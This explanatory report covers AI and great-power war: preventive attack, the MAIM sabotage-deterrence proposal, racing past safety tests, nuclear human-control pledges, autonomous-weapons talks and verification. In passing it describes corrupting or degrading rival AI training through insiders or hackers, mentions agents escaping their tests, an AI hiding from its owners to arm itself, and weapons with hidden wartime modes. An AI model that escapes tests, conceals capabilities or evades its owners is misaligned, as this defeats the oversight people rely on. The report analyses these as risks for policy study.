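Secrecy could also make war more likely. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises work with Alexandre Debs which argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment. If rivals could see the investment clearly, the investing state would expect them to attack before it grew stronger, so it would not invest and there would be no war. Military investment in AI is hard to see clearly because a data centre that trains a model for war looks much like one that trains a model for business.

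### What nuclear weapons change

These calculations leave out nuclear retaliation. Suppose the declining state would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war, ten times the value of what it is fighting over. In the first example, attacking was 15 units better than waiting. A 1.5 per cent chance that the war turned nuclear would cancel that gain.

Nuclear weapons also protect a state after its rival has pulled ahead. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

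| Situation of the declining state | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| War costs 15 units | 35 | 20 |
| War costs 40 units | 10 | 20 |
| War costs 15 units and has a 3 per cent chance of turning nuclear | 5 | 20 |
| War costs 15 units, but nuclear weapons will protect the state later | 35 | 40 |

The case for preventive war is therefore strongest if leaders think that AI will let a rival destroy their nuclear weapons or stop them in flight. Fearon, like Geist, doubts that it could. He notes that even a country with a perfect missile shield would have to worry about bombs smuggled into its cities. But in another essay in the Kreps and colleagues collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to become useless might attack an AI project that would never have threatened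 it.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of such a war to be low. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This makes sense in Fearon's terms. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and the AGI may make attacking easier. A state that is behind has to guess what its rival's AI will do and would be attacking a stronger enemy.

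### A proposal to deter AI projects with sabotage

Turchin and Denkenberger warned in 2018 that a country losing the AI race might attack its rival's AI facilities, chip factories and scientists, perhaps with cyber or nuclear weapons, even if a private company owned the project. They applied a rule from chess that the side losing its advantage must attack. Chess is a poor guide here because the losses in a war, unlike captured pieces, still matter after it ends.

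In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that this danger could be a source of stability. They say rivals would have reason to stop any state that tried to build a superintelligence, because that state could use it to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since every major power could sabotage such a project, none should expect to finish one. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

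A state would begin with spying, to learn how far its rival had got. It might then bribe or blackmail an insider to corrupt the training data, or send hackers to degrade the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI, though Hendrycks and colleagues think the strikes are probably unnecessary. Moving the computers underground would not help much. Construction would take three to five times as long, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage the work.

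In the earlier example, sabotage lets the declining state stop power from shifting with little loss. If it loses 5 units by sabotaging the project and keeps its 50 per cent chance of winning, its position is worth 45 units instead of 20. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to start the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to work to maintain such a standoff. They want states to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, and to build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. An AI might carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, to protect the owner's secrets.

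### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can tell when a bomb has exploded. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks such a clear line, because AI improves month by month and a government would have to decide when a rival's model became intolerable. Lonergan (2025) adds in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that it is hard to threaten a state over a technology whose features nobody can yet describe. The threatening state may also be dealing with private companies whose interests differ from their government's.

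Even a clear line would be useless if countries couldn't tell when a rival had crossed it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to be able to follow American progress, because China is good at espionage and American AI projects are unlikely to be secure enough to keep it out. But the paper notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore have accurate information about an American project and see no reason to stop it until it was too late.

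Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so secret sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. But a victim that blames a fault learns nothing about the risk of racing and will try again. A country could also mistake a real fault for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent country. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation are weak against an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.

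Threatening to respond in kind may also fail to protect the leader in the race from sabotage. Suppose the leader's AI projects are worth 90 units and the follower's 50. If each side destroys the other's projects, the leader loses more and its advantage disappears, so the follower might welcome the exchange, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse than sabotage, which would make a wider war more likely.

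Better computer security could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, states could threaten them only with missile attacks. In the example above, sabotage was worth 25 units more than waiting, but a 2.5 per cent chance of nuclear war would cancel that advantage.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful work is to make those threats less dangerous. This is a reasonable answer to people who dislike the idea of sabotage, but states would still have trouble seeing a rival's progress and agreeing on how much progress should trigger sabotage.

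History also gives some reason to doubt the premise. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, although even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme but let China build the bomb. States have been more willing to attack the programmes of countries that had no nuclear weapons, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States did in Iran in 2025. This fits the calculations above, but superintelligence might frighten governments more than another country's bomb did.

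A similar proposal before Hendrycks and colleagues' relied on international agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on the most advanced AI, enforced by air strikes on data centres that broke it. An agreed ban could state in advance what counts as a violation, whereas under MAIM each government decides for itself when to strike.

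Others would rather reduce the reasons to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare to survive whatever course the race takes by making its AI industry harder to disable and learning to counter new AI weapons quickly. A country that expects to cope with a rival's AI has less to fear from waiting. The weakness of this approach is that leaders would have to feel safe without knowing what they will face.

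### Fielding systems before they are safe

A race could also cause a catastrophe without a deliberate attack, because governments might use AI before making it safe. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called this "technology roulette" in 2018. Each country accepts a risk of accidents to avoid falling behind, but the accidents may harm everyone.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the choice of whether to race as a balance between the advantage a state expects from being first and the risks it sees in hurrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's lead gains the leader 30 units and loses the other state 30. Each state that skips its safety tests creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident in which each state would lose 200 units, or 20 on average. Whatever its rival does, each state is 10 units better off skipping the tests.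 If both skip them, neither gains a lead and each loses 40 units on average.

If each state stood to lose 400 units from an accident, testing would become the better choice whatever the rival did. Governments that take accidents seriously enough could therefore slow down out of self-interest, even without a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in a close race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of an AI. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists feared might set fire to the atmosphere. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and that calculations put the risk below that. A 10 per cent risk would be about 33,000 times Compton's limit. But Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, so the test is weak evidence of how careful people would be during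 a race.

States have hurried weapons and warning systems into service before. The Soviet Union activated the Oko warning system in 1982, the year before its false alarm, and Petrov later said he had not yet fully trusted it. In 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to field interceptors against long-range missiles within two years, before it had finished testing them. Neither case involved modern AI, and an interceptor that misses is less dangerous than an AI that attacks the wrong country.

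The clearest recent signs of haste come from companies. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. Two possible examples are OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra despite its possibly "Critical" hacking ability and the escape of the agents from their tests, though competition may not have caused either. This haste matters to armed forces because many now depend on commercial models. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all dropped their earlier bans on military use of their models.

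There is also evidence against Danzig's fear. Horowitz sees caution in the American armed forces, and there is no well-documented case of a state knowingly fielding an unsafe AI weapon because a rival was ahead. Accidents can also make AI less useful to the country that rushed it into service. RAND (2026) argues that AI's value to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accidents and misuse, and warns that damaging incidents may keep happening.

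### Do Washington and Beijing act as if AI will be decisive?

American and Chinese leaders often talk as if the race for stronger AI will start a war. The Belfer Center quotes President Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" and President Xi's call for complete self-reliance in the technology. In 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and his government told agencies in its action plan to remove rules that slowed AI down.

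Some Americans have gone further than their government. In 2026, the analyst Jacob Stokes wrote that Washington should consider attacking Chinese data centres if China was close to building AGI first. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but during a war with the United States that had other causes, not to stop anyone from building stronger AI.

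Military spending suggests more modest expectations. The Pentagon's 2026 budget for AI and autonomy was little more than 1 per cent of American defence spending. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output. The same share today would be about $120 billion, roughly nine times the Pentagon's AI budget. But private companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does, so a government that wanted a decisive AI might hope to take over theirs.

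China's plans look gradual too. It aims to modernise its armed forces by 2035, partly through "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and other advanced technologies. Its laws require companies to cooperate with the security services on request, so the armed forces can draw on civilian AI. But a target as distant as 2035 does not suggest that China expects a single breakthrough to be decisive. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and use it better. In that case, spying on American companies would serve China better than attacking them.

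The two governments compete over chips and models, but their presidents have also discussed limits on military AI. None of this looks like preparation for a preventive war. If American leaders did believe that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, they would have a strong reason to avoid a race for it, because a rival that shared the belief could hardly let the United States win. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this belief, combined with the assumption that states put their survival first, implies that a race would greatly increase the risk of war between great powers.

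### Would AI change the balance of power too slowly?

Lonergan, following Horowitz, compares AI to electricity, which is not itself a weapon but improves many other things. If AI strengthens armed forces in this way, its effects will arrive over years, as engineers and soldiers learn to use it. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, new training and thousands of small decisions that people will disagree about. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that armed forces would need more than a few years after that to make wide use of it. Given the progress of 2026, AGI may arrive sooner than he expected, but the delay between invention and use could still be long.

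Powell's reasoning implies that such a slow change would make preventive war much less attractive, because a declining state could always wait another year. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because she sees the period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, as the most dangerous. Openness should help, as Debs and Monteiro's work suggests. A faster race is harder to defend, because it would shorten this period of doubt but also make the shift in power more sudden.

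Cyberattack is the military capability most likely to change suddenly rather than gradually. A rival can use a new model to break into networks without first building factories or training a new generation of officers. The jump in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests that a single model release could turn a rival from a manageable threat into an alarming one.

But the software that makes such a jump possible spreads quickly, and open models are only four to six months behind the leading ones. So short a lead would justify a war only if a government believed its rival could turn that lead into a lasting military advantage within half a year.

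## What limits on military AI have governments accepted, and which dangers do they address?

Governments have accepted few limits on military AI. The most widely shared is that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is also the limit governments have the least reason to break. No treaty deals specifically with military AI, and none of the international commitments provides for inspections.

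| Limit | Who accepted it | What it asks for | Does it bind? | How could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | The two presidents | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Politically only | No agreed way |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Human control of the whole nuclear command system | No | Published policies and voluntary reports |
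| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | 165 states in committee | Discussion and voluntary cooperation | No | Little to check |
| Expert text on autonomous weapons, 2026 | A group of states, by consensus | Enough human judgement and control to obey the laws of war | Creates no new obligations, according to Turkey | No agreed way |
| US-Chinese understanding, November 2026 | The two presidents, according to an American minister | Human involvement in major military actions | No published text | No agreed way |
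| American law and Pentagon policy | The United States | Human action to carry out a nuclear order, and human judgement over the use of force | Inside the US government | Congress can ask, but rivals cannot |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In a briefing published by The American Presidency Project, an American official said the two countries had never made such a statement before. The statement is one sentence of the readout and covers only the final decision, so it would permit Lin's fully automated chain of warning and advice as long as the president made that decision.

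A year later, the UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which called for human control and oversight of the entire system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies that bar AI from starting a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The preamble names shorter response times, automation bias and misleading outputs as dangers, but the resolution is a recommendation, and it sets no minimum time for a decision and no standard for the information behind it.

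Every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United Nations reports that nine countries voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, and that 44 abstained. China, India and Pakistan must therefore have abstained.

Several of these governments nevertheless accept the principle. Britain and France say they keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. This commitment is broader than the US-Chinese statement because it includes the information a leader receives. India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The nuclear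 states seem to dislike other countries setting the terms. In December 2026, 75 states that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the Indian news site ETV Bharat reported.

Congress also put the principle into US law in the defence act for 2025, which declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for people to take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear order. This guards against AI launching nuclear weapons by itself, but not against AI persuading the president to launch them.

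### What did Trump and Xi agree in 2026?

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China published nearly matching texts announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calling it AI. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, the announcement gave no date for the channel to open and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. China's foreign ministry also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue*.

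The result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November is much less clear. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

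These are three different rules. If humans must be involved in every military decision, a drone is not allowed to pick a target by itself. If a human need only be involved in launching a major operation, a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose every target. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which rule the presidents had in mind.

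Trump himself spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). China's account was more general than Bessent's. Its state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That may describe a proposal rather than an agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

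The understanding could still be useful. If a drone attacks without orders, one government can complain that the attack contradicts what the other's president said in private. But officers have no rule to follow until the two governments write the understanding down.

### Autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its group of government experts agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible future instrument. The group's chair listed them in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparations for the conference. They include a description of the weapons concerned, a requirement for human judgement and control so that attacks comply with the laws of war, and measures to reduce risk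 throughout a weapon's life. They would also require that users be able to understand the weapon's likely effects.

The description decides which weapons a future rule would cover. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In the final negotiations, the chair stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation and send a drone against it, the choice counts as human, but if they tell the drone to attack any tank it finds, the drone selects the target and the description covers it.

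The text is less demanding than it sounds. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant, direct human control. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

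In November the treaty's members met to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. The members agreed only to spend two more years working on an instrument, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

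Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Countries that want a ban on autonomous weapons could write a treaty outside the U.N. talks, as they did for landmines in 1997. They could finish it without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind either country. It might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable and harder to sell.

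For now, national rules matter more. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that they be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, and officials decide what level of judgment is appropriate. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to protect human responsibility and soldiers' skills have not passed, according to Frudd.

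### Voluntary principles and company rules

Most other commitments cover military AI in general and require little. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted in committee against a UN resolution encouraging states to discuss the risks and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The following year, the United States voted against a similar text, which its delegation said risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

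Support from the great powers has also weakened at the international summits on responsible military AI. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a voluntary "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Companies can set limits through their contracts. Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use. Anthropic works with the Pentagon too, but in February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models to run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted permission for all lawful uses, then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

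The dispute shows that a company's limits can matter enough for a government to fight them. But they are a poor foundation for international safety, because a government can switch suppliers or run an open-weight model. Anthropic's two exceptions also don't cover the use that worries Johnson most, an AI adviser whose proposals officers approve without much thought.

### Which dangers do these limits address?

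A rule that a human must authorise a nuclear launch addresses automated launch, one of the six routes from AI to nuclear war. The rule is incomplete even for that route, because a state could keep a human in charge of launching and still let software choose the targets. The table covers all six routes and adds a seventh danger, Johnson's fear that officers will trust an AI adviser too much.

| Danger | Closest limit | What it leaves open |
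|---|---|---|
| A machine launches nuclear weapons | The 2024 US-Chinese statement and similar national policies | Russia and North Korea have joined no such joint statement |
| Leaders have too little time | None; resolution 80/23 only mentions the danger | A human may have three minutes to decide |
| AI fails in a power grid or a conventional force | Testing and review of some weapons | Most software outside nuclear command |
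| Forged or mistaken information reaches leaders | British and French policy on "informing" decisions | How officials should check a report |
| Hackers enter nuclear command | None specific to AI | Spying that looks like preparation for an attack |
| AI makes a first strike look possible | None | Tracking of submarines and mobile launchers |
| Officers trust an adviser too much | Human judgement in the expert text on autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems, which fire nothing themselves |

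Governments have accepted the limit that restricts them least, and it adds little to what they would have done anyway. As Horowitz argues, leaders want to control escalation themselves, so most would refuse to hand the launch decision to a machine even if no rival had promised the same. By contrast, if using AI to track submarines were banned, each country would want its rivals to obey the ban while it kept tracking their submarines.

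A public promise still has some value. A dictator who distrusts his officers may be tempted to automate retaliation, and the promise gives those officers and other governments an argument against doing so.

It is harder to write a rule against commanders trusting AI advice too much, because a human is already involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. An agreement that named specific decisions humans must make, such as any strike on a radar that serves nuclear forces, would be more useful than another promise of human control.

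These limits would also do little about an AI that armed itself for its own purposes, because if it hid from its owners, the agreements they signed would not constrain it.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Limits on autonomy in weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Missiles are large and take months to build, so an inspector's count of 50 launchers at a base will still be roughly right a week later. But two drones that came from the same factory and look identical may run different software, so that one waits for a pilot's approval before attacking and the other attacks by itself. An update could turn the first into the second in minutes, and copying it to 10,000 drones would cost almost nothing.

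If a country let inspectors see its code, they would need to confirm that the same code was running on the weapons, and check again after each update. A digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole program, can reveal whether anyone has changed it. But inspectors would have to trust the weapon's computer to report the correct fingerprint. The country would also worry that a rival that had studied the code might learn how to fool it. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the expert text should require states to share source code or training data.

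Inspectors could not learn how a machine-learning system behaves by reading its code, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. They would have to test it. If a system wrongly attacked once in every 10,000 encounters, inspectors running 1,000 independent trials would have less than a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it happen. They would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance. If the owner had hidden a mode that switches on only in wartime, inspectors might never find that mode.

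Human control is even harder to verify because it depends on how people behave. An inspector could watch an officer press the button that approves a strike, but would not learn whether the officer had thought about it. Sealed logs could record how long each decision took and how often officers refused a strike. Investigators could open the logs after an accident, but a state at war would be very unlikely to show them to its enemy.

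Inspectors can physically check compliance with some limits, for example by seeing whether a bomber has a cockpit or whether a country stores warheads apart from its missiles. The expert group's emphasis on capability may also help, because an army that captures a drone can examine it for software that selects targets. This is easier than proving whether a pilot was flying the drone when it attacked.

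### What could governments do without inspections?

Governments have made the most progress on hotlines, but a call saying that an attack was a malfunction is weak evidence if the caller would probably say the same after a deliberate attack. Suppose a Chinese drone attacks an American ship, and the United States thinks a malfunction and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If China would call to report a malfunction 90 per cent of the time after a real one, but also 60 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, its call raises the chance of a malfunction only from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose instead that China sends codes that disable the other drones nearby. If it would do that 80 per cent of the time after a malfunction and only 10 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, the chance of a malfunction rises from 50 to 89 per cent.

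A channel for AI incidents would therefore work best if the two sides agreed in advance what information to send along with any apology. They could start with a list of incidents that require a call, such as a drone losing contact with its operators near the other side's ships. Neither side would need inspectors to enforce the list, because the side that encounters the drone would already know about the incident.

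Shared test standards would help each country avoid its own accidents. Governments could exchange methods, such as how to test a targeting program against jamming, without revealing their results. Even a distrustful rival would gain, since another country's malfunctioning system could hit it. But outsiders would not know whether a country had applied the standards.

Giving governments more time to decide would address more of the dangers in the table than any other proposal. A government with a day to respond can check whether a video is forged, find a software fault and challenge the advice of an AI system. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. If two countries removed the warheads from their silo-based missiles and needed six hours to put them back, neither could launch those missiles in response to a false alarm that lasted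 20 minutes. Both could still retaliate from submarines after a real attack.

The main objection is that in a crisis both sides might rush to refit their warheads for fear of finishing second. A country that depends on its silos would also risk losing those missiles if its rival broke its word, so the proposal is more realistic for countries with plenty of submarines or well-hidden launchers. A leader could also decide privately never to launch on warning alone. Rivals could not verify this decision, but it would make the country safer from its own false alarms whatever they did.

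The remaining proposal is to keep AI out of certain functions. A ban on letting AI advise leaders about nuclear use would be almost impossible to check, because an official could break it with a laptop. Bans on conduct near a rival's forces are more practical. If two countries agreed to keep autonomous drones at least 100 kilometres from each other's submarine bases, each could watch for violations with its own sensors. A country might miss a quiet underwater drone, but it could show the other government evidence of any it caught.
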